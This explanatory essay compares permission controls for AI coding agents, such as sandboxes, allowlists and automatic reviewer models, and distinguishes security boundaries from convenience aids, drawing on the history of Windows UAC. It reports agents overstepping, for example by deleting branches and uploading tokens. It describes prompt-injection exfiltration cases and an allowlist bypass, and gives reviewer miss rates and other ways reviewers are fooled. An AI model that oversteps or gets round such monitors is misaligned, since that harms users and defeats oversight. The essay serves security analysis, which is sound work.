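# How safety controls framed as conveniences shape user trust in autonomous agents

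## How agents ask for permission, and what now answers for the user

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking actions, not only by producing text. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the agents inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's own computer. The model itself still only writes text, so it acts by writing requests in a fixed format, known as tool calls, to run a shell command, fetch a web page or change lines in a file, for example. The program around the model carries out each request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. Permission controls apply after the model writes a request and before the program carries it out.

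Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of one such control, lists four reasons a tool call can do damage. The agent may understand the goal but overstep, such as by using a credential it found. It may misjudge what an action will affect and treat a shared resource as a test copy. It may pursue a goal of its own. Or it may fall for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to make it follow their instructions instead of the user's. Anthropic has logged internal incidents in which one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

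### Four controls and two questions

The simplest control is the approval prompt, a dialog that shows one tool call and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, only read operations run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Prompts interrupt users, and people who see many of them tend to stop reading them, so every vendor offers ways to reduce the number.

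An allow rule is a user's standing permission for a class of tool calls, and an allowlist is a set of these rules. Microsoft's VS Code guide, *Manage approvals and permissions*, describes how users typically create a rule. When a prompt appears for a command such as `npm run build`, the user can approve it once, approve every command that begins with those words for the rest of the session, or save that approval permanently. Claude Code also accepts deny rules, which block a class of calls, and ask rules, which force a prompt.

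A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the one in Codex, which uses the built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS and the bubblewrap tool on Linux. In the usual mode, a command can change files inside the project's workspace but needs approval to go beyond it. Any program the command starts, such as a package manager or a test runner, inherits the same limits.

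The newest control is the automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that approves or blocks tool calls in the user's place. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, OpenAI and Cursor call theirs Auto-review, and Microsoft calls a similar feature "Assisted permissions".

Prompts, allow rules and automatic reviewers determine whether an action may run, while a sandbox limits what it can reach once it runs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all make this distinction in their documentation. If a VS Code user turns off every prompt but leaves the sandbox on, the sandbox still limits which files and network addresses terminal commands can reach, although it does not cover all other tools. Without a sandbox, one mistaken approval exposes whatever the user's account can reach, even if the user reads each prompt carefully.

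### One command under five settings

Suppose an agent has finished a small fix and asks to run `git push`. This command in Git, a system programmers commonly use to track changes to code, copies changes from one computer to a remote repository, often on a service such as GitHub. Pushing is routine, but it shares the changes with colleagues and can start an automatic deployment. A variant, the force push, overwrites the remote history and can erase other people's work.

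Under manual approval, the program stops and shows the user the command. If the user approves, the command runs with the user's own credentials and network connection.

If the user has set an allow rule for commands that begin with `git push`, the program compares the text of each request with the rule and runs any match without asking. The user still made the decision, but did so before seeing this particular push. Microsoft notes that approving a prefix also covers other arguments after it. A force push can differ from an ordinary push by a single argument, so a rule written for ordinary pushes also allows force pushes.

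By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox without internet access, so the operating system blocks a push as it would any other network connection. The agent can then request an exception from a person or an automatic reviewer. If the user has already allowed network access inside the sandbox, the push can succeed without a request for approval. Claude Code grants network access more narrowly. The agent lists the hosts the command needs, the reviewer considers the list together with the command, and an approval opens those hosts for that command only.

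Under an automatic reviewer, a second model decides whether to allow an action by applying written policy to the whole situation instead of matching text. Anthropic's current rules allow a push to most branches of the repository in which the agent is working. They block force pushes, pushes that would carry secrets to a public repository, and any attempt to redirect pushes to a new remote address that the user did not name. If the user has said "don't push", the reviewer blocks even a harmless push. A user who wants a force push has to name the branch, because general permission does not clear the block. But the reviewer finds these instructions by rereading the conversation each time, and the message that set a limit can drop out when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic therefore advises a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

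The vendor can also change what the reviewer allows. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, the reviewer blocked every direct push to a repository's default branch, usually the main line of the code. It now allows these pushes unless their content triggers another rule. A user who had learned from experience what auto mode blocks would have had to reread the documentation to learn of the change.

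In bypass mode the agent acts without approval prompts or an automatic reviewer, so a force push runs as readily as an ordinary one. Claude Code's flag for this is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and the first interactive session with it opens a dialog in which the user accepts responsibility for what follows. Even then, deny rules still block actions, ask rules still prompt the user, and an attempt to delete the user's home directory normally does too. Any other protection has to come from outside the agent's program, such as a container around it or branch protection on the remote server.

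### Inside an automatic reviewer

Most tool calls in auto mode never reach Anthropic's reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the disk go to the reviewer.

This order lets a user's existing allow rules bypass the reviewer. Many users have built up broad rules to avoid prompts, such as one that permits every Python command, and a Python script can do almost anything. Claude Code ignores these broad rules while auto mode is on but keeps narrower ones. A leftover rule for `git push` would ordinarily approve a force push that the reviewer would have blocked.

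In the design that Anthropic published, the reviewer receives little beyond the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot justify a bad action by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly agreed to it. It also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions arrive through those results. If a file contains an instruction to send a password to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the reviewer can compare the attempted transfer with the user's request without seeing the file. The drawback is that the reviewer cannot check where the agent got its information. When an agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the number came from a real query or the model made it up.

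The review has two stages. First, a quick filter reads this input and produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. Only flagged actions go to the slower second stage, which saves computation. There, the same model reads the same input again and reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Because this stage can only release actions the filter has stopped, it removes many false alarms but also lets through a few dangerous actions that would otherwise have been blocked.

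A separate check scans the results of tool calls for text that resembles an injection attempt and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent receives the result. An attacker then has to get past this scan, steer the agent into making a harmful request, and get a reviewer that never received the planted text to accept that request as something the user wanted.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code does not normally ask the user what to do. Instead, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes approval prompts. Auto mode starts again once the user approves the pending action. Scripted runs often have no user to ask. In its engineering account, Anthropic described ending such a run at the threshold, but under the current documentation the agent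 continues without running the blocked action.

Some requests still go straight to the user, including those covered by ask rules and the agent's first attempt to read a file outside the working directories. In the terminal, a command that would delete the home directory or another critical path opens a prompt with a two-minute countdown, which Anthropic has set to refuse the command if the user doesn't answer. But auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the user loses some ordinary conversation along with the permission prompts.

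OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the Codex reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have waited for a person's approval. These are mainly attempts to leave the sandbox, along with calls to outside tools that require their own approval. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review, so a shell command that overwrites a file in the workspace can run unreviewed in Codex. Claude Code would send a comparable command to its reviewer unless a rule had already allowed or blocked it. In Codex, however, the operating system enforces limits on what the unreviewed command can do. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, though users can add one.

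The two companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer receives a condensed transcript, including the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and can make its own read-only checks. This gives it context that Anthropic's reviewer lacks, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. When Anthropic gave its own reviewer the fuller input, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. That test covered one model and a small set of cases, and it does not settle how OpenAI's differently built reviewer would perform. Codex is also stricter about repeated denials, aborting the agent's current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

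According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, a call on the allowlist runs immediately, and any other call that can run in the sandbox runs there. Only the remaining calls go to the reviewer, along with the user's current request and any custom instructions. The reviewer can allow the call, send the agent to find another approach, or show the user an ordinary approval prompt. On platforms where Cursor has no sandbox, calls that aren't on the allowlist go directly to the reviewer, so users there get one less layer of protection from the same setting.

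### Release dates and current defaults

All three reviewers came out within about two months of each other. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan and presented it as a safer alternative to bypass mode. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April, and Cursor released its reviewer in May with version 3.6 of its editor. Anthropic made auto mode generally available on 10 July.

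At that point users still had to choose auto mode. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*, a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac, that the change had taken effect. Anthropic had also changed what it compared the reviewer with. In March it had offered the reviewer mainly to people who would otherwise have skipped all checks, but in August it argued that the reviewer did at least as well as a typical user clicking through prompts.

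In August, Manual mode was still the default for enterprise customers and for developers who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. A 22 October update announced the same default for most other Claude apps.

| Where a session starts | What answers approval requests by default | Documentation |
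|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code, all plans, recent versions | Automatic reviewer | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| The same, in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law | The user | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Scripted Claude Code runs, recent versions | No one: calls that need approval fail unless the developer has arranged for it | Anthropic, November 2026 |
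| Most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Automatic reviewer, from a rollout due in the last week of October | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Codex | The user, at the edge of the sandbox | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot sessions in VS Code | The user, unless an organisation has set another level | Microsoft, November 2026 |

A default matters most to people who never open the settings. Claude Code users who hadn't chosen a starting mode now start in auto mode, with the automatic reviewer, and get a notice about it. Those who had chosen another mode keep it, though they may be prompted once to switch. In the terminal, the notice appears only at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode. After that, the status bar shows which mode is on, and Shift+Tab changes it. For people who work manually, approval prompts for shell commands now usually include an option that approves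 the command and turns on auto mode for the rest of the session.

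## What makes a control a security boundary

A security boundary is a limit that the vendor commits to enforcing, so any way around it counts as a defect the vendor should fix. An aid, also called a guardrail, makes harm less likely, but the vendor does not commit to it stopping any given harmful action. A sandbox and an automatic reviewer can both stop the same force push, but users have different reasons to rely on each. The operating system applies a sandbox's limits in the same way to every command, while a reviewer makes a new judgement each time, and its vendor expects some of those judgements to be wrong.

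### Microsoft's criteria and the two tests

This usage is clearest in Microsoft's policy on which Windows flaws it repairs, *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in September 2018. The policy defines a boundary as a logical separation between areas with different levels of trust, such as the kernel (the core of the operating system) and ordinary programs. A Windows component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one. If a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough to act on, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, it normally leaves the flaw for a later version of Windows. In a draft from that June, quoted in The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), the first of these criteria was whether the flaw broke a "promise" that Microsoft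 had committed to defending.

A sandbox may or may not be a security boundary, because the word describes only a technique. Microsoft lists the AppContainer sandbox in Windows as a boundary and commits to fixing escapes from it. Windows Server Containers also isolate programs, but they share one kernel, and Microsoft says it does not treat them as a robust boundary. It tells customers whose containers might attack each other to use a stronger kind of container.

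Defence in depth means stacking several protections so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Microsoft uses the label for features that help against a threat but have limits by design, and by default it does not fix bypasses of these features. It reasons that a bypass does little harm alone because the attacker also needs a vulnerability in a real boundary or another technique, such as tricking the user. This reasoning depends on there being a boundary behind the feature, and an automatic reviewer without a sandbox has none between the agent and the user's files.

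Two tests can be used to judge whether a control is a security boundary, and they can give different answers. One is whether enforcement is deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same result. A sandbox passes this test, as does a program that compares commands with an allowlist, but an automatic reviewer fails it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak's account of how Cursor built its reviewer, describes how the developers ran each case repeatedly to find those that the reviewer might allow six times and block four times.

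The other test is whether the vendor treats a way around the control as a defect. Deterministic controls can fail this test. For example, VS Code matches commands against approval rules only on a best-effort basis, and Microsoft warns in *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* that a match does not prove a command's effects are safe. A control that relies on a model's judgement can hardly pass, because no patch can rule out further misjudgements. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers misled its automated reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI is working on those cases but does not expect this kind of system to provide "deterministic guarantees". The data company Snowflake similarly says in *Permission modes* that its own auto mode is not a security boundary because its decisions are probabilistic.

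Many products combine the two kinds of control, and the weak point is often the way out of the sandbox. A sandbox with a reviewer at its exit is deterministic only for commands that stay inside. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, when a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the agent can rerun it outside if the reviewer approves. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command past those limits. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

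### The User Account Control precedent

Microsoft had to explain the difference between a boundary and an aid long before it published its criteria. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which ran even an administrator's programs with ordinary rights. When a program needed more rights, Windows greyed out the desktop and asked the user to allow or cancel. Microsoft calls granting these extra rights "elevation".

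In February 2007 the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich set out the company's position in a blog post, *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*. He defined a security boundary as "a wall through which code and data can't pass" unless a security policy authorises it. Windows puts such a wall between different users' accounts. But when an administrator approved an elevation, the elevated program ran in the same account as the administrator's other programs. It shared files and settings with them, so a malicious program could tamper with something the elevated program would later use. Microsoft had left such paths open to keep older software working and to make Windows easier to use. Since elevation was not a boundary, Russinovich wrote, possible attacks on it, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs".

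In his 2009 article *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich said that the main purpose of elevation in User Account Control (UAC) was convenience, not security. He said Microsoft had originally wanted a real boundary between ordinary and elevated programs but dropped the goal because of usability and compatibility. He still thought UAC was worth having because, without it, most people would have kept running everything with full rights, and developers would have had little reason to write software that didn't need those rights.

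Russinovich conceded that the consent prompt "looks and smells like a security feature" and that many people thought it would let them keep malware from gaining administrator rights. Microsoft's presentation had encouraged this belief. After talking to Russinovich, the blogger kurtsh (2007) wrote in *Mark's Advice to Windows Vista users on Security & Access Elevation* that the Windows team had grouped four features under one name to show how much it had done against malware, and had then marketed the result heavily. Russinovich said in Softpedia's *Top Vista Mitigations Are Not Security Features* that even some Microsoft employees who worked in security believed the company was making guarantees and were disturbed to learn otherwise.

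Others also lost the distinction when they repeated it. The technology site Neowin reported the 2007 post under the headline "Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature", although Russinovich had denied only that it was a boundary. Two years later, a reader commenting on Within Windows' *UAC, UAC, go away, come again some other day* quoted an early Microsoft description of UAC as "a core security feature". He had understood UAC to be a security feature but not a boundary, and complained that Microsoft now sometimes seemed to deny that it was even a security feature. These two examples don't show how many users were confused.

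The position left security researchers with little reason to report a bypass. A researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, had noticed a potential one years earlier and kept it to himself because there was "no point reporting it". He counts 81 techniques in a public collection of UAC bypasses. Microsoft has fixed some of them in major updates without officially acknowledging it, but others still work on the latest version of Windows 11. Malware regularly uses known bypasses.

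Microsoft made a different commitment for UAC's replacement. *Administrator protection on Windows 11* (Holdsworth, 2024) announced a "new security boundary" and said Microsoft would fix any security bugs reported in it. Microsoft also changed the design so that elevated programs run under a separate, hidden account. At Microsoft's invitation, the Project Zero researcher examined the feature before release and found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, including one that used the behaviour he had not bothered to report under UAC. Microsoft fixed all nine. But by December 2025 it had disabled the feature while it dealt with an application compatibility problem, and in April 2026 it still said only that it would release the feature at a later date.

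### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

When an automatic reviewer comes with no guarantee, users have to judge it by its error rates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Anthropic published false-alarm and miss rates for auto mode in March 2026. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Its quick first-stage filter alone would have missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions and 1.8% of the leak attempts, but with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%.

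In April, Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The second figure covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The reviewer let most of those extra cases through because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed.

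Anthropic added newer figures in August. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the miss rate across the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

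| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic overstepping | Not published | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds | Not published | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after changes | Not published | 7% |
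| Anthropic, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from a study of human approvers | 1,053 | 11% |

The vendors tested different cases, so the table does not rank their products. The miss rate was highest on Anthropic's only real cases, where the reviewer had to decide how far a user's permission extended, which is harder than recognising an obvious theft. Cursor has published less. Gomes and McPeak describe a test set of 6,122 labelled examples from internal use, plus synthetic dangerous cases, and say that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but they give no miss rate.

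One independent test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, compared two vendors directly by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, so the zero reflects the models more than the reviewer. OpenAI's result is better evidence about its reviewer, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded without one. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

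### From a miss rate to a risk

Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous actions during a long project, and the reviewer has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the reviewer stops all five is 0.83⁵, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 61%. With a 7% miss rate, that chance would be about 30%.

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which implies a 38% to 83% chance of at least one miss over five independent actions. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic took its cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

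The assumption that misses are independent is doubtful even without an attacker. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. If it takes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for one force push, it may well do the same for the next. In the extreme case, the chance of any miss across five such actions would be only 17%, but a miss would let all five through.

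The calculation is even less reliable against attackers, because they don't choose requests at random from a vendor's test set. They can try out requests on their own copy of the product, keep the wording that works and use it against many people. The miss rate for that wording could be close to 100%, whatever the average is. Vendors limit repeated denials within a session, which makes guessing harder but doesn't help once an attacker has found a request that passes.

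A success rate for single attempts can greatly understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. Anthropic's containment account reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not a reviewer's. They also don't show that adapting the attack worked better than repeating it, because at exactly 0.1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once nearly 10% of the time.

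Dangerous actions are also rare, which affects what users can learn from experience. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues drew from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous and Anthropic's March rates apply, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless calls for every dangerous one attempted, so only about one block in fifty would be justified. It would miss a dangerous call about once in 59,000 calls. A user could work for a long time, see only needless blocks and conclude that the reviewer was too strict. Across ten million calls by many users, the reviewer would miss about 170 dangerous ones.

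### An allowlist, a network limit and a human approver

The two tests can also give different results for a single control. In October 2025, Cursor's security documentation said that the company did not consider its allowlist "a security control", described it as a best-effort system and warned that bypasses might be possible. On 14 January 2026, a bypass nevertheless received a number in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), an attacker using prompt injection could run certain commands that the user had neither listed nor approved. The record rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.2 out of 10, refers to Cursor's own advisory and says that version 2.3 fixed it.

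A vendor's disclaimer does not settle whether the CVE Program will count a flaw as a vulnerability. One test in the program's older *CVE Counting Rules* was whether a mistake or design oversight violated the system's security policy. Users of Cursor's allowlist had been told a simple policy, that commands outside the list require approval. Cursor fixed this breach of the policy, but that did not commit it to fixing the next one, just as Microsoft's unannounced repairs did not make UAC a security boundary. The allowlist therefore remained an aid, though its rule was clear enough for outsiders to recognise a violation. By July 2026, Cursor was recommending it to people who wanted "deterministic behavior", which promises consistency but not protection against attack.

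The network limit in Claude Cowork failed in a different way. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork blocked connections to all but a list of permitted addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service for Cowork to function. An outside party reported that a malicious file in a user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The limit allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was permitted.

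Nothing crossed a boundary here by a narrow definition, but Microsoft's first question concerns a boundary's goal or intent, and a user would reasonably take the goal to be keeping files away from strangers. A deterministic limit protects a user only as far as its rule matches what the user wants to prevent. Anthropic treated the case as a defect. Inside the virtual machine, Cowork now passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own credentials, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic also concluded that permitting an address grants access to everything the service there can do. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* similarly warns users that access to an allowed service can permit changes and deployments as well as reading.

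When a person must approve an agent's actions, the mechanism that holds each action until someone clicks can be a security boundary, but the person's judgement cannot. A vendor can undertake to fix any way around the mechanism. Anthropic did this for Claude Code, changing it to wait for the user to decide whether to trust a folder after reports that files in an untrusted project could cause code to run before then. For UAC, by contrast, Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* did not count even a complete bypass of an administrator's consent prompt as a vulnerability. A silent bypass of the replacement feature does count, but the Project Zero researcher expects malware to keep gaining administrator rights by getting users to accept the prompt.

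Vendors cannot fix a user's mistaken approval with a software patch, and an automatic reviewer that checks for the user's consent can repeat the mistake. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a reviewer would have found nothing unusual because the instruction came from the user. A network limit that blocked the outside address would have stopped the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

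## What vendors promise and what they disclaim

"Framing" can refer to any of three ways vendors present automatic reviewers to users. They say the reviewer reduces interruptions, they deny that it is a security boundary, and they advertise the protection it gives. Cursor did all three in the short forum post that launched Auto-review. It offered longer runs "with fewer approval prompts, while keeping execution safe", then told users to treat the mode as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

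A vendor can describe a control as a convenience, deny that it is a boundary, or advertise its test results, and can do any one of these without the others. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests the Claude Code sandbox to people who want to work "with fewer prompts", although the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits. Readers can therefore infer little about a control's strength from a description of the interruptions it saves. A vendor that denies a control is a boundary is stating what it will not promise, and advertised test results show how often the control worked under the test conditions.

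Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft all say their reviewers reduce interruptions, and all attach some disclaimer. They differ more in how they advertise protection. Anthropic publishes the most safety results and bases the strongest claims on them. OpenAI also publishes results and calls its reviewer a safer default. Cursor recommends its reviewer as safe but has published less evidence. In its VS Code guide, Microsoft makes almost no safety claim for Assisted permissions.

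### The names of the modes

Anthropic's name, auto mode, refers only to the automation, while Auto-review, the name OpenAI and Cursor both chose, also refers to the check. Microsoft's name, Assisted permissions, implies that the user still takes part in the decision. This is partly true, because the user must confirm any call that the model declines to approve. In Claude Code, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent rather than to the user.

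Vendors also use different names for the setting that removes all checks. OpenAI calls it Full Access, Cursor calls it Run Everything and Microsoft calls it Allow all, with `/yolo` as a typed shortcut in some sessions. Anthropic's wording warns of danger in the command-line flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and in the toggle that makes the mode available in its VS Code extension, but the label in the menu for choosing a mode is only "Bypass permissions".

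Anthropic labels the mode in which the user reviews each action "Manual" on screen, but its value in settings files is still `default`. A user who sets the starting mode to `default` therefore gets Manual, even on plans where new sessions start in auto mode by default.

Companies that include another vendor's feature in their products do not always repeat the vendor's disclaimer. VS Code can also run Codex, and Microsoft's guide describes each of the three Codex settings in one line. The guide includes a caution about Full Access but not about Auto-review, which it describes only as sending requests "to an automatic reviewer instead of prompting you".

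### Where each statement appears

Cursor both recommends and disclaims its Auto-review mode. In documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied on 26 June, Cursor called it the "safest useful setup for most people". The word "useful" limits the claim, because Cursor was not saying that the mode is safer than approving every call by hand. A heading further down the page read "Auto-review is not a security boundary".

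The forum post recommended the allowlist and approving actions themselves to people who wanted "strict control". But Cursor's *Agent Security* describes all the run modes, from the allowlist to the reviewer, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". The stricter option is more predictable, but Cursor makes no stronger promise about it.

The disclaimer did not persuade everyone who replied to the forum post. One user asked for Auto-review without the sandbox, which is the only layer that the operating system enforces. He wrote that he did not understand the sandbox's value and concluded, "No need for sandbox at all." A single comment cannot show how common that view is.

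| Vendor and place | Claim | Disclaimer | Position of the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, launch, March 2026 | A "safer long-running alternative" to bypass mode | Reduces risk but "doesn't eliminate it entirely" | Under "What to expect" |
| Anthropic, engineering account, March 2026 | "a safer way to skip permissions" | "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" | End of the results |
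| Anthropic, new default, August 2026 | "matched or outperformed manual review" | "does not eliminate risk" | Last paragraph |
| Anthropic, documentation, September 2026 | "background safety checks" | "does not guarantee safety" | Warning box in the section on auto mode |
| Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, April 2026 | "a safer default" | Not to be treated as "a guarantee of security" | Under "Notes of Caution", near the end |
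| OpenAI, documentation | "improves the default operating point" | "not a deterministic security guarantee" | Same sentence, in the closing list of limits |
| Cursor, forum post | "keeping execution safe" | "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" | After the description of the checks |
| Cursor, documentation copied by Tech Dev Notes, June 2026 | "safest useful setup for most people" | "not a security boundary" | Its own heading |
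| Gomes and McPeak at Cursor | "improve safety" | No denial that it is a boundary | None |
| Microsoft, VS Code guide, November 2026 | A model assesses each call | "does not replace your judgment" | Below the list of levels; a warning dialog also appears on first use |

Anthropic's August announcement places its disclaimer farthest from its claim. In the subheading, Anthropic claims that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review. The statement that the feature "does not eliminate risk" comes in the final paragraph of a page listed as a 16-minute read, after the instructions for changing modes. In the same paragraph, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

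Some sentences in that announcement sound close to a guarantee. Anthropic says that sending code or secrets to an outside party is in a category that the reviewer is "designed to never approve". Users therefore cannot authorise such an action in auto mode, but the rule blocks it only if the reviewer recognises it. In October, when Anthropic extended the feature to most Claude apps, it added an update that says more simply that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". Anthropic also notes in the update that the safety data in the article covers only Claude Code.

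Anthropic supports its claims with examples from its own offices and from customers. In one, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units a computing cluster uses to run programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. This shows that the reviewer can prevent serious damage, but not how often it does. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the feature is "doing real work". This evidence is weaker because a count of blocks does not separate dangerous actions from false alarms.

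Anthropic's advice on isolation has also changed. When it launched auto mode in March, Anthropic wrote that it continued "to recommend using it in isolated environments". By September, a table in its documentation listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", with a note that a sandbox or container "adds defense in depth". The same table listed isolation as "Required" for an unattended run in bypass mode.

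Microsoft's Windows policy treats a boundary as the main protection and defence in depth as a supplement. Anthropic's table reverses these roles, making the enforced limit an optional extra and the reviewer, which comes with no guarantee, the main control. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer between March and September, which may explain the change. But in its May account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic made the usual distinction. It said of auto mode that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and described sandboxes and network limits as a way to "set a hard boundary" on what an agent can reach.

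Users who do not read documentation depend on what the product shows them. VS Code shows a warning dialog and requires confirmation the first time a user selects Assisted permissions, as it does for Allow all. Claude Code requires comparable confirmation only before bypass mode. Users can switch into auto mode with a keystroke, without seeing a dialog, and those who start in it by default get a notice with a link to the documentation. On that page, the warning that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" appears after a summary of the mode as "background safety checks" and a table listing it as needing no isolation.

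### Why vendors make both kinds of statement

These vendors justify interrupting users less partly on safety grounds. In a section headed "Approval friction harms security", Trębacz and colleagues write that users frustrated by prompts switch to Full Access, write allow rules that are far too broad, or approve commands without understanding them. Gomes and McPeak argue that asking too often "creates its own safety problem". On this view, users are safer with a reviewer they tolerate than with a stricter control they turn off.

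Both companies therefore publish interruption figures. OpenAI says that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In its example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer cut interruptions from 720 to 3. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in Auto-review lead to at least one interruption. These figures measure convenience, and they are evidence of safety only to the extent that users would otherwise have approved actions carelessly or removed the checks.

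Whether a mode is "safer" also depends on what it is compared with. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "a substantial improvement" for people who skip all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, because they replace their own judgement with that of a fallible model. An automated reviewer can do better than the average user in the August comparison and still guarantee nothing, so the claim and the disclaimer in that announcement can both be true. But people who carefully review commands can learn much more from the March account than from the August headline.

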